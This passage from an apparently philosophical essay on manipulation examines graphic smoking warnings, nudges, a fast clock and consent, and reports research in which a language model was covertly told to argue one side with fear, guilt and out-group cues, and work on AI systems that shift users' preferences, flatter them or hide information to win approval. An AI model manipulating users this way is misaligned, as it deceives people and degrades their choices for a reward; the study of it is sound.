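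## Is a vivid but accurate emotional appeal manipulative?

The second test case is a graphic but true account of lung cancer, meant to frighten a smoker into quitting. Many governments require similar warnings on cigarette packets, usually a photograph of diseased lungs or a damaged mouth next to a short text.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, thinks it would be a mistake to call such campaigns manipulative, even if they aim at "a healthy level of fear". He also thinks appeals to hatred, fear and xenophobia in support of an aggressive war seem manipulative because of how they use emotion. Most people would probably agree on both. It is harder to explain the difference without relying on the fact that we approve of quitting smoking and disapprove of aggressive wars.

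### Does fear bypass reason?

Most smokers already know that smoking causes cancer, so a photograph of a tumour may give them no new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 2012 discussion by the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, uses portrayals of this kind as an example of non-rational influence that is not obviously manipulative.

Emotional appeals are a problem for the bypassing account, which defines manipulation as influence that bypasses rational deliberation. If emotions are no part of rational deliberation, then every effective warning photograph is manipulative. Churchill's wartime speeches and any appeal that evokes sympathy for the disadvantaged are manipulative too, though Noggle lists both as emotional appeals that don't seem so. If some emotions are part of rational deliberation, the photographs may be acceptable, but war propaganda might be too,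 and the account doesn't tell us how to separate them.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, accept that emotions can be part of rational thought and say that good deliberation takes relevant emotional information into account in an appropriate way. This is sensible, but how it classifies an emotional appeal depends mostly on what counts as "relevant" and "appropriate". Anthropic's rule about Claude's emotional appeals depends in the same way on what counts as "accurate and relevant".

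El-Sayed and colleagues also describe a distinction of Blumenthal-Barby's that makes the bypassing account more precise. *Reason-bypassing* manipulation operates outside the target's awareness and her rational evaluation, while *reason-countering* manipulation triggers emotions or desires that she is aware of, even if they contradict her reasoned judgement.

A warning photograph is hardly reason-bypassing in this sense, because the smoker knows that she is frightened. Whether it is reason-countering depends on what she already thinks. Many smokers believe they ought to quit but keep smoking because they crave cigarettes, so the fear supports their judgement. Another smoker may have thought it over and decided that the pleasure is worth the risk, so the fear opposes her judgement. But she might have decided this because she badly underestimates the risk. If so, the photograph could improve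 her thinking, and it would be odd to condemn it only because it opposes her judgement.

### When does fear fit its object?

A more promising way to separate good emotional appeals from bad ones is to ask whether the emotion fits its object, meaning that the object has the feature the emotion responds to. Fear responds to danger, anger to wrongdoing and grief to loss. Lung cancer is dangerous, so fear fits it. A campaign that made the smoker ashamed of herself would be harder to defend, since a dangerous habit isn't necessarily a shameful one. Many warning photographs are revolting, and disgust may well fit the tumour in the picture, but it is less clear that it fits the cigarette in the smoker's hand.

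Even the right kind of emotion can be too strong or too weak. People should fear a harm more when it is more likely or more serious, so a one-in-five chance of a fatal illness deserves more fear than a one-in-five-thousand chance. Nobody has a formula for how much more, so each risk presumably has a range of fitting levels of fear. A tester could confidently judge a message that left someone far outside that range, but would be much less confident near its edges.

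A person can feel too little fear as well as too much. A smoker might know the statistics and yet feel nothing about them, so that her beliefs are accurate but her emotions don't fit them. If a photograph makes her feel some of the fear that the statistics warrant, it improves her state of mind without giving her any new information. This seems to be the best explanation of why a graphic warning that contains nothing new need not be manipulative.

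Fear can also be of the right kind and strength for one thing but be directed at another. Noggle discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater is likely to start a nuclear war. Extreme fear is a fitting response to nuclear war. Whether it was a fitting response to Goldwater's candidacy depends on how much his election would have raised the risk of war, and the explosion gave viewers no evidence about that. This problem is smaller for the smoking photograph, because cigarettes do cause the disease it shows.

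Whether an emotion fits is also a separate question from whether it is useful. A smoker whose fear of cancer is far out of proportion to the danger may live longer because the fear makes her quit.

### One message and two smokers

Suppose that 20 out of every 100 people who smoke as much as Nadia and Joan will develop a serious lung disease. Nadia thinks the number is 5, and Joan thinks it is 35. Both read the same true account of one patient's illness, which raises Nadia's estimate to 15 and Joan's to 45.

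| Estimates out of 100 | Nadia | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before reading | 5 | 35 |
| Estimate after reading | 15 | 45 |
| True figure | 20 | 20 |
| Error before reading | 15 | 15 |
| Error after reading | 5 | 25 |

The account makes Nadia's estimate of the risk more accurate and Joan's less accurate. If their fear rises with their estimates, Nadia's fear becomes more proportionate to the risk, while Joan's becomes even more excessive.

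The norm-deviation test, applied strictly, counts the message as manipulative in both cases, because Nadia's new belief is still false. We can avoid this by adding Noggle's qualification that the influence must make her fall short *more than she already does*. Let *b* be a reader's estimate before reading, *r* the amount by which the message raises it, and *t* the true figure. The message makes her belief less accurate if |*b* + *r* − *t*| is greater than |*b* − *t*|. If *r* is positive, this happens whenever *b* is greater than *t* − *r*/2, which is 15 in our example. So a reader who starts at 17 and ends at 27 has a less accurate belief than before, even though she began by underestimating the risk.

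With this qualification, the message manipulates Joan but not Nadia under the norm-deviation account, though its makers did the same thing to both. Averages can hide this difference. If 700 of 1,000 readers are like Nadia and 300 are like Joan, the average error falls from 15 to 11, even though the 300 end up further from the truth than they were before. A campaign manager could truthfully report that the public is better informed.

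Printing the true figure next to the story might help both women. A chatbot could also ask each of them what she thinks the risk is before deciding what to show her. If Joan answered "35" and the chatbot frightened her anyway, that would be much harder to excuse than showing everyone the same picture in a packet.

Barnhill's clause about self-interest might change the verdict on Joan, because it counts only failings that usually harm a person or are likely to harm her in this case. Excessive fear in general harms people by keeping them awake and stopping them from doing things they would enjoy, but excessive fear *of smoking* usually helps a smoker. Whether the message manipulates Joan therefore depends on how broadly we describe her failing, and Barnhill's definition includes no obvious way to choose.

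The other accounts don't distinguish the two women by their estimates. The bypassing verdict should be the same for both, because the story works on them in the same way. One patient's illness is almost no evidence of how common the disease is, so Nadia has reached a better belief for a poor reason. Under Tarsney's test, the verdict depends only on whether each woman would endorse her resulting choice under semi-ideal conditions. If both quit and both would endorse quitting, the message is not manipulative with respect to that choice, even for Joan.

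The covert-influence verdict depends on what the readers notice. A photograph that covers half a cigarette packet is hard to miss, and most smokers can guess that it is meant to frighten them. If that is enough to make *A* true, the test rules out manipulation of Joan as well as Nadia. But a reader may not realise that a single patient's face can affect her estimate more than a statistic would. If *A* requires her to know this, the influence may be hidden after all. Two women with identical estimates could therefore get different verdicts because one had read about the psychology of risk. The Daisy advertisement is a problem for versions of the account that require a hidden intention. As Noggle points out, its makers were plainly trying to turn voters against Goldwater, yet people cite it as a paradigm of political manipulation.

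### Do graphic warnings change beliefs?

The example assumes that a vivid message changes what smokers believe about the risk, but real warnings may work differently. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California to have either pictures with text on the front and back of their own cigarette packets or text alone on the side. During the four-week trial, 40 percent of the smokers with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34 percent of those with text alone. At the end, 5.7 percent of the picture group and 3.8 percent of the text group had not smoked for at least a week.

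In a later analysis of the same trial, Brewer and his colleagues found that the pictures drew more attention, provoked stronger negative feelings and made people think more about the harms of smoking. But the pictures changed almost none of the beliefs and attitudes the researchers measured. They were also larger and more prominent than the text, so the trial does not show how much of the effect came from their emotional content.

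If warnings mostly affect fear and attention, we have to judge those effects directly, which is harder than checking people's estimates of the risk against the true figure. The result is consistent with the favourable explanation of graphic warnings, in which smokers who already know the risk begin to feel and think about it as they should. But we can't tell from the trial's group averages how many participants were already too frightened.

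### What the sender thinks and feels

Under the trickery account, whether the message is manipulative depends on what the people who made it think. If they think the fear it causes is appropriate, *J* is false and they have manipulated neither Nadia nor Joan. If instead an official privately considers the danger trivial and only wants to reduce hospital costs, *J* is true for both women, even though he has improved Nadia's beliefs and feelings.

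More realistically, an official might accept the true figure but think that only terror makes people quit, and so try to cause more fear than the risk deserves. Under the trickery account he has acted manipulatively, even if his motive is kind, like the father who exaggerates the dangers of motorcycles. A colleague who aims for a fitting level of fear, but foresees that some readers like Joan will end up with too much, is less open to the charge, because the excess fear is a side effect the colleague expects but does not try to produce.

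Many people usually work on a public campaign, which makes *J* difficult to apply. Noggle asks whose attitudes would count if dozens of people worked on a political advertisement. They might be everyone's, the majority's, the final decision-maker's or the messenger's. He considers this a serious challenge to the influencer's standard in politics. The same question arises for a warning photograph that a committee chose, an agency designed and a minister approved.

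The political theorist Keith Dowding proposed a related rule in *Emotional appeals in politics and deliberation* (2018), as part of a set of ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy. According to Noggle, Dowding sets two conditions under which an emotional appeal is neither coercive nor manipulative: whatever produces the emotion in the target must also have produced it in the persuader, and the emotions the persuader expresses must be genuine.

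A speaker can therefore break the rule even if he feels the same emotion as his audience, when he feels it for a different reason. Noggle's example is a politician who fears immigration because immigrants might become citizens and vote for the other party. He breaks the rule if he stirs up voters' fear by presenting immigrants as potential criminals.

Dowding's conditions are meant to be sufficient for an appeal to be free of manipulation, so an appeal that fails them is not necessarily manipulative. If the conditions were also necessary, many reasonable appeals would count as manipulative. For example, an oncologist who has seen hundreds of tumours may no longer feel anything when she shows a patient a photograph of one. A health official who has never smoked has no reason to fear smoking on her own account, although she might be afraid for smokers.

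Dowding's rule also seems too lenient. The volunteer whose burglary stories left a widow too scared to sleep was sincerely afraid of burglars himself, presumably because of the same stories. He satisfies both conditions, so he does not count as manipulative under the rule.

How Dowding's rule applies to a language model is unclear. If the model has no emotions, nothing can have made it afraid, so none of its appeals to fear can satisfy the rule, not even a plain and accurate account of lung cancer that a user asked for. We would then need another way to tell which of the model's appeals are acceptable.

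### True but selective messages

An accurate message can also mislead by what it leaves out. In the 1988 American presidential election, the "Willie Horton" advertisement attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, with the story of a convicted murderer who committed further violent crimes while on temporary release from prison under the state's programme. The crimes happened, but to judge the programme, voters would also need to know how many prisoners the state released without incident, which the advertisement left out.

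The smoking photograph is selective too. It shows a smoker who got cancer but none who didn't, and it leaves out the fact that many people enjoy cigarettes. Leaving out the enjoyment seems harmless, because smokers already know whether they like smoking. Leaving out the smokers who didn't get cancer is more serious if the viewer doesn't know how common the disease is. So whether an omission matters depends a good deal on what the target already knows, and few voters in 1988 knew the missing figures about prisoners.

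Even dry information can be selective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nutrition labels, which might subtly lead shoppers to choose food for its effect on their health rather than its taste. Like leaving out the pleasure of smoking, this seems a fairly weak case of manipulation, because shoppers can find out how food tastes by eating it.

Leaving out facts fits the covert-influence account better than vividness does, because a missing fact is easier to overlook than a frightening photograph. Whether *E* is true depends on how easily the target could discover the omission. On the trickery account, the verdict depends on why the sender left the fact out. On the norm-deviation account, it depends on whether the target now believes something false or pays too much attention to one side.

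Tarsney's test is useful here because its semi-ideal conditions include all available relevant information. An evaluator could show one group the original message and another group the same message plus the omitted facts, then compare their choices. This would require deciding which omitted facts are relevant, but not how much fear is fitting.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

A chatbot can adjust its appeal after each reply, whereas a cigarette packet shows everyone the same picture. El-Sayed and colleagues consider this adaptability one of the main reasons persuasion by generative AI carries new risks. They define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. They also acknowledge that rational persuasion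 and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for instance, might cite proven health benefits and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

Their paper maps the mechanisms that manipulative outputs use. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, took eight "manipulative cues" from this work and counted how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used them in conversation:

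- appeals to fear,
- appeals to guilt,
- othering and maligning, meaning attributing bad characteristics to an out-group,
- making someone doubt her environment, such as the people around her or the news,
- making her doubt her own perception,
- false promises,
- pressure to conform, and
- false urgency or scarcity.

The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places, from 0 to 100, then learned more about it and rated it again. The researchers then invited them to sign a petition and to donate part of their payment to a campaign group, which was in fact fictitious. In the other experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between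 a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements.

About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which the researchers had given the covert goal of arguing for one side. For half of this second group, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative cues. For the other half, they gave it no instruction to use the cues and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

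The table shows the odds of a change in belief with the model, divided by the odds after reading the cards. A figure above 1 means the model was more effective than the cards.

| Odds ratio compared with the cards | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief reversed, model told to use cues | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Belief reversed, covert goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Belief strengthened, model told to use cues | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
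| Belief strengthened, covert goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |

For example, among people who began on the other side of a policy question, about 49 percent changed sides after talking to the model given the cues, compared with about 46 percent after talking to the model given only the covert goal and 31 percent after reading the cards. Both versions of the model also persuaded more people than the cards did to sign a petition and, in the finance experiments, to stake a bonus.

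In health, the model with only a covert goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model's answers on medical topics duller, and participants rated it more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive because they looked like other users' reviews. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, so an evaluation in one country may not predict results in another.

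Akbulut and colleagues measured the cues only in the policy conversations. The most common cues were appeals to fear and guilt and the maligning of out-groups. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's responses when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the covert goal. Even so, the difference between the two versions' effects on people's policy views and actions was not statistically significant.

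In a corrected analysis, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it maligned an out-group or made them doubt their environment. These are correlations, not adjusted for the number of comparisons, and they have several possible explanations. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when participants were already resisting. Still, the results give little support for estimating a model's influence by counting its cues.

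The results also don't show whether the conversations made people's beliefs worse. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes that came from good arguments. On their scale, Nadia and Joan would both have moved by 10 points. A policy question, unlike the risk of lung disease, has no agreed true figure to check the result against.

Participants' opinions of the model are relevant to the covert-influence account. In the policy experiments, they rated the statement that the chatbot was balanced and objective at 3.70 out of 5 on average when it had only the covert goal, and 3.50 when it was also instructed to use cues. Yet the model argued for one side in every conversation. Anyone who thinks a hidden intention is enough for manipulation could suspect all of these conversations, including the many responses without a cue.

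### Does a truthful appeal to fear count as a cue?

Under the definitions in the paper's appendix, a vivid but accurate emotional appeal does not count as a manipulative cue. The appendix defines an appeal to fear as causing "excessive negative emotions" by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, so an accurate account of lung cancer that produced a fitting level of fear would not qualify. This is narrower than the definition by Kenton and colleagues, which they conceded might cover graphic images of the dangers of smoking and emotionally moving stories. It is close to the norm-deviation account but also requires the message itself to be inaccurate. Joan's fear is excessive, but the story she read exaggerated nothing, so it would not count as a cue even for her.

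The definition of an appeal to guilt covers making someone feel that she has acted wrongly, has harmed others, or is acting badly by failing to do something, whether or not this is true. If a model truthfully tells a father that his smoking at home is making his daughter's asthma worse, and he feels guilty, that appears to be a manipulative cue, even though his guilt may be warranted. A truthful warning that smoking may kill him would not be a manipulative cue, even if it made him afraid.

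Several of the other definitions also don't depend on whether the appeal is accurate. Raising questions about the validity of a news source counts as making someone doubt her environment, even if the source is unreliable. "False urgency" covers pressuring someone by emphasising a limited timeframe, and its definition doesn't require the deadline to be false. A total count of the eight cues therefore mixes appeals that are inaccurate by definition with others that could be accurate. That may be reasonable for a warning system, but it makes the 8.8 percent hard to interpret as a rate of manipulation.

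Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model as a judge to find the cues. They first tested it on clear examples labeled by two to five academic experts on persuasion and related subjects, and its labels were correct 94.8 percent of the time. They then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it left out the obvious negatives. On this set, the new version's labels matched those of two human annotators only 57.3 percent of the time.

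Experts also labelled a small sample of the harder cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable, though conservative, notion of the cues. They may be right, but 0.15 is still very low, and the sample was small.

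Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable. To apply the definition of an appeal to fear, an annotator has to know how great the danger is and how much fear it deserves. The information card against facial recognition mentions documented cases in which police jailed innocent people. A model that repeated this would be accurate, but it would be exaggerating if it told a participant to expect her own arrest. Well-informed and poorly informed annotators would label many sentences between these two extremes differently, even if they understood the definition the same way.

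## Is a nudge that the person has approved manipulative?

In the third test case, an office canteen puts the fruit at eye level, and one employee approves of this, including its effect on her own lunches. Her approval does not by itself settle whether the canteen is manipulating her, because none of the four tests includes the target's approval as a criterion. It can change a test's verdict only by changing a fact that the test depends on. Whether it does so depends on when she gave it and what she knew at the time.

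"She approves" could mean at least four things:

- She set up the nudge herself, for instance by rearranging her own kitchen.
- The canteen manager explained the plan and its likely effect, and she agreed to it beforehand.
- She found out after six months of eating more fruit, and was pleased.
- Nobody asked her, but she would have said yes.

All four concern the means. She could share the manager's wish for healthier lunches and still resent how the shelf is arranged. Agreement about goals also raises separate problems.

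Agreeing beforehand matters most under the covert-influence account. If the manager told her about the shelf and its effect, *A* is true, at least for as long as she remembers. Approval six months later doesn't make *A* true, because she was unaware of the influence while it was working. The approval she would have given if asked doesn't either, since people can be unaware of things they would welcome.

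Approval matters less under the other accounts. The nudge is manipulative under the trickery account if the manager thinks the fruit gets more of her attention than it deserves, and under the norm-deviation account if it actually does. Her approval is some evidence that it doesn't, but the verdict would be the same if she had never heard of the plan. Under the bypassing account, the verdict depends on whether she deliberates at the counter. Someone who agreed to the arrangement after careful thought may still pick up an apple two months later without thinking.

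### Nudging oneself

Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, propose that people use what behavioural scientists know about choice architecture to redesign their own surroundings. They call this self-nudging. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep the jar in the fridge, so that she has to wait before spreading it and has time to reconsider. Someone who checks social media too often can make a news site the first page her browser opens.

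People who design nudges usually know much more about them than the people they nudge, and Reijula and Hertwig want to remove this difference. They looked at 14 studies of food placement and found none in which the researchers had told participants what they had changed or why it might work, so the participants had no chance to approve the changes in advance. But a self-nudger has to know how her surroundings affect her before she can rearrange them.

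Precommitment, an older idea related to self-nudging, means restricting one's own future choices in advance. Homer's Odysseus has his men tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ariely and Wertenbroch found that people are willing to set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them. These arrangements look more like coercion than manipulation, if they are either, because Odysseus knows exactly what is holding him and why. A self-nudge leaves the options open, so it has to work through convenience, or through what the person notices, feels or believes, and influence of that kind could be manipulative.

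According to Reijula and Hertwig, self-nudging doesn't threaten autonomy because no outside party changes the person's surroundings in ways that bypass her deliberation. Nobody else has to be involved, but whether she deliberates depends on the nudge. The jar in the fridge gives her more time to think. But Reijula and Hertwig also suggest that someone who wants to give more to charity could think of her donations as exceptional expenses. They cite a 2015 study in which this description raised donations, apparently because donors thought less about the effect on their budgets. If she gives every month, her donations are not exceptional, and the method probably works best when she doesn't think about that.

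### A clock set ten minutes fast

A fast clock, which is also on Cohen's list of everyday manipulations, raises the same problem more sharply. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) wrote in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* that people who are always late set their watches ahead "in hopes of fooling themselves". Klein (2007) points out in *The Procastinator’s Clock* that setting a clock fast "only works if you forget you did it".

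Suppose Clara has to leave home at 8.00 and is usually late. On Sunday evening she sets her bedroom clock ten minutes fast, and nothing else in the room shows the time. At 7.45 on Monday the clock reads 7.55. If she has forgotten what she did, she thinks she has five minutes left, and hurries. If she remembers, she subtracts ten minutes and stays in bed. If she remembers that the clock is fast but thinks it is only four minutes fast, she takes the time to be 7.51 and gains six minutes. In each case, the clock makes her act earlier by exactly as many minutes as it misleads her. (It might also startle her before she has done the subtraction, but then the false belief lasts only a second or two.)

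On Sunday evening Clara knows the right time, knows what she is doing and has thought about it, so nothing is misleading her yet. Suppose that by Monday she has forgotten. She still reasons well from what the clock shows, so *D* is true and the strict bypassing test classifies the case as "not manipulative". But her belief about the time is false, so *F* is true, and she knew on Sunday that it would be false, so *J* is true.

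The other verdicts depend on whether we credit her on Monday with what she knew on Sunday.

| | Clara on Sunday evening | Clara on Monday, without Sunday's knowledge | Clara on Monday, credited with Sunday's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing (strict reading) | not manipulative | not manipulative | not manipulative |
| Covert influence | ruled out | not ruled out | ruled out |
| Trickery | not manipulative | manipulative | not manipulative |
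| Norm deviation | not manipulative | manipulative | not manipulative |

In the last column, Clara knows that the clock is fast because she set it, so the influence is not hidden from her and she has nobody to trick. In the middle column, Clara on Sunday is the influencer, and Clara on Monday is a target who doesn't know about the influence. The trickery account is about attempts, so the manipulative act takes place on Sunday, and it would still be an attempt if she remembered everything on Monday.

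The last column is hard to accept. If Clara still knew on Monday what she knew on Sunday, she would subtract ten minutes and the clock would have no effect. Since she hurries, she must believe it is 7.55, and that makes *F* true no matter who set the clock.

A better way to reach the same verdicts is to add a condition that the influencer and the target must be different people. Reijula and Hertwig seem to rely on something like this when they say that no outside party is involved. The condition fits ordinary speech, since we more readily say that people deceive themselves than that they manipulate themselves. But none of the four tests contains it, and it is hard to square with another part of Reijula and Hertwig's paper. They are sympathetic to George Ainslie's picture of the self as a population of competing desires that bargain with one another, and they recommend self-nudges as a tool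 for that bargaining. On that picture, Clara on Sunday and Clara on Monday are like two parties to a bargain, one of whom is lying to the other about the time.

An online essay, *Experiments with a random clock*, calls the fixed shift a "rookie approach" and recommends adding some uncertainty. Being late gets worse quickly, whereas the time saved by leaving later is worth less, so a person who is unsure of the time has a reason to leave early. Suppose Clara's clock is fast by an unpredictable amount between zero and twenty minutes, and she knows this. She can remember the arrangement and still hurry, without believing anything false. The clock would then pass all four tests, unless we count not knowing the exact time as a fault.

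### Asking an assistant to set the clock

Now suppose Clara tells an AI assistant that she is always late, and asks it to run her bedroom clock ten minutes fast on mornings it chooses, without reminding her. This would probably work better than setting the clock herself, because she can forget about the arrangement while the assistant keeps track of it. Schelling's *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* describes a similar arrangement between people, in which we give a trustworthy friend authority to police our calories or cigarettes.

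On Monday morning Clara has the same false belief as before, so *F* is still true. It is usually hard to say whether *J* is true of software, but here Clara supplied the judgement herself when she asked for a time she knew would be wrong. The influencer and the target are no longer the same person, so only her consent could keep this from being manipulation.

The covert-influence verdict depends on how the assistant answers if Clara asks whether the clock is right. If it tells her the truth, *E* is true and the test rules out manipulation, but she can then undo the scheme just by asking. If it lies and says yes, as she told it to on Sunday, *E* is probably false. Odysseus gave his men a similar order to ignore whatever he said later, but he knew throughout that he had given it, whereas Clara has forgotten hers and so can't consider whether she still agrees with it.

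Manipulation seems to remain manipulation when the person consents to it, even if the consent makes it permissible. In the same way, a patient who consents to an operation has still been cut, although the cut is now permissible. Theft is different, because if I lend you my car, you haven't stolen it at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, for example, that misdirection in games and playing on the emotions in drama are forms of manipulation that are not wrong in those settings. This view also fits Wood's advice to keep moral judgement out of the definition, and it lets us say that Clara consented to an influence that would mislead her.

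A rule that an assistant must never manipulate its users would therefore forbid it from doing what Clara asked, at least under the trickery and norm-deviation accounts. If that seems too strict, the developer can add an exception for consent to the rule without changing the definition of manipulation.

### Can an influence produce its own approval?

An exception for consent should apply only if the consent is valid. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so before applying the exception to Clara, we would have to know whether someone had manipulated her into agreeing. Approval given afterwards is especially suspect. The employee who has eaten fruit for six months may approve because she has discovered that she likes it, or because the canteen has changed her tastes and she now judges the canteen by her new tastes.

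*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for AI systems. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and endorsing what the assistant did. At the start, she might have been horrified by this outcome and called the influence manipulative.

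Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem by letting a person be in any of several cognitive states, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In state θ, she scores the system's actions with a reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and those actions can move her from one state to another. She can therefore score the same action differently depending on her state when she judges it.

For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state he scores being shown them at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores them at +100. If we add up the scores Bob gives at the time over *H* rounds, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories earns

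> −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

If doing nothing earns zero, converting Bob is the better choice with three or more rounds. If only the final Bob's opinion counts, it is better even with one round. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles the second case, because people compare answers after reading them. A model can then gain by flattering people or hiding information from them, as long as they prefer its answer in the end.

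None of this affects the four tests, which don't count approval in the system's favour. It matters to anyone who wants to treat approval as an excuse. They could count only approval that came before the influence, only approval the person would still give if fully informed, or only approval the person remains free to withdraw.

**Earlier approval.** If the system had to satisfy Bob's original preferences, it would leave him alone. But a person's original preferences may be bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. If the chatbot kept following those preferences, it would go on encouraging the patterns even if he was about to question them. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first asked him, following his original preferences would mean converting him again whenever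 he began to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in".

A person who approves a change in advance can also be wrong about what it will be like. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but will dislike the life once he has it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

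We could instead ask whether the person still approves when she knows how the influence worked, perhaps under semi-ideal conditions. This would expose approval that rests on ignorance. Clara, for example, could read a record of her mornings every Sunday and decide whether to continue. But Bob the conspiracy theorist might learn exactly how the system converted him and be grateful for it, just as a student may be grateful to a teacher who changed her mind about opera. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. So we can't always determine which approval to trust from who approves and when.

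Reijula and Hertwig say that a self-nudger decides how hard her nudge will be to reverse. Being able to withdraw protects people against influences they come to dislike. It protects Clara less, since she can't cancel the arrangement while she has forgotten about it, and it may not protect Bob at all, because he no longer wants to leave. Asking him again at intervals wouldn't help if he repeats that he wants more of the same, but pausing the influence first might. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob returns to his natural state when the system does nothing, so we could switch it off, wait, and then ask him. That wouldn't work for lasting changes.

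Carroll and colleagues also consider a much stricter rule, under which a system may influence a person only if the result scores at least as high as leaving the person alone, under the reward function of every state the person could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this rule. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

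Their model has no direct way to represent a person's preferences about how a system changes her, an important omission that they acknowledge. Clara expressed such a preference on Sunday when she asked the assistant to mislead her about the time and, we can assume, about nothing else. A person's approval of a method might help us judge an influence even when her approval of the result is worth little. But the influence could also change her preferences about methods.

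### What do surveys of approval show?

The canteen manager hasn't asked the employee, but he might say that most people like this kind of nudge, and he would have some evidence. Surveys by Hagman and colleagues in 2015, and by Sunstein, Lucia Reisch and Julius Rauber in 2017, found majority support for most common nudges in most of the countries they covered. An earlier survey of six European countries by Reisch and Sunstein also found strong support overall, though markedly less in Hungary and Denmark.

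People can approve of a nudge as a policy and still think it interferes with them. Jung and Mellers reported in 2016 that people broadly accept nudges aimed at automatic thinking, including opt-out defaults, but also see them as threats to their autonomy and freedom of choice.

People also seem to judge nudges differently when they imagine the nudges affecting someone else. UCLA Anderson Review's *Are You Nudging Me?* describes two experiments by Bang, Shu and Weber (2018). In one, 242 participants read explanations of three nudges, such as giving diners smaller plates so that they eat less, and rated them from 1 to 7. When a restaurant supplied the plates, participants rated the nudge's effectiveness at 4.24 on themselves and 4.57 on others. The more effective they thought a nudge would be on other people, the more acceptable they found it, but this link was weaker when they were thinking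 of themselves. So people who approve of smaller plates in a survey may be thinking mainly of the effect on others.

Participants were no less willing to accept a nudge when they knew how it worked, which is consistent with the experiments on disclosed defaults. They found nudges more acceptable from a friend than from a business or the government, and Bang, Shu and Weber suspect that this difference depends on the designer's perceived intentions. In their second experiment, with 226 people, participants who had experienced a framing effect thought such nudges were more effective than did those who had only read about them. Someone who approves of a nudge from a description may therefore underestimate its effect on her.

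If a perfect survey found that 80 percent of a company's 1,000 employees approve of the fruit display, the manager still wouldn't know whether a particular employee was one of the 200 who don't. Now suppose the canteen has five such nudges, each with the support of 80 percent of the staff. If the objections are independent of one another, only about 33 percent of employees approve of all five (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). It is even possible that every employee rejects one of the five, because a different fifth of the staff could object to each.

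The people who object needn't be confused about their own interests. Reijula and Hertwig describe a man who craves sweets and thinks they're worth the weight gain, and a woman who hardly saves because she cares more about how she lives than how long. An expert might diagnose both with poor self-control, although their choices are consistent with what they want now and in the long run. A canteen can't arrange its one display differently for each customer. An AI assistant talks to one person at a time and could ask whether she approves of a nudge, so its developers have much less excuse for relying on majority approval.

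## Is steering people towards their own goals manipulative?

A person can want the result of an influence without having approved of how it works. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to get her to stick to her decision.

The encyclopedia doesn't specify the tactic. Suppose Irving tells her that her friends will drop her if she goes back, which he knows is untrue, and this frightens her into staying away. Her fear rests on a false belief, so *F* is true. Irving knows this, so *J* is also true. Her earlier decision doesn't change either fact. None of the four tests depends on whether the influencer and the target share a goal.

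Some definitions count influence as manipulation only if it goes against what the target wants. Under Robert Goodin's 1980 test, manipulation must be both deceptive and "contrary to the putative will" of the people subject to it. Whitfield likewise requires that the manipulator try to get the target to do or want something other than what the manipulator thinks the target wants. To apply either definition, we have to know what Tonya's will is on the evening she is tempted. If it is still her decision to leave, Irving is not manipulating her, however much he lies. That is hard to accept, because his lie would work the same way whichever of her wishes we called her will.

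### Four ways to raise a contribution

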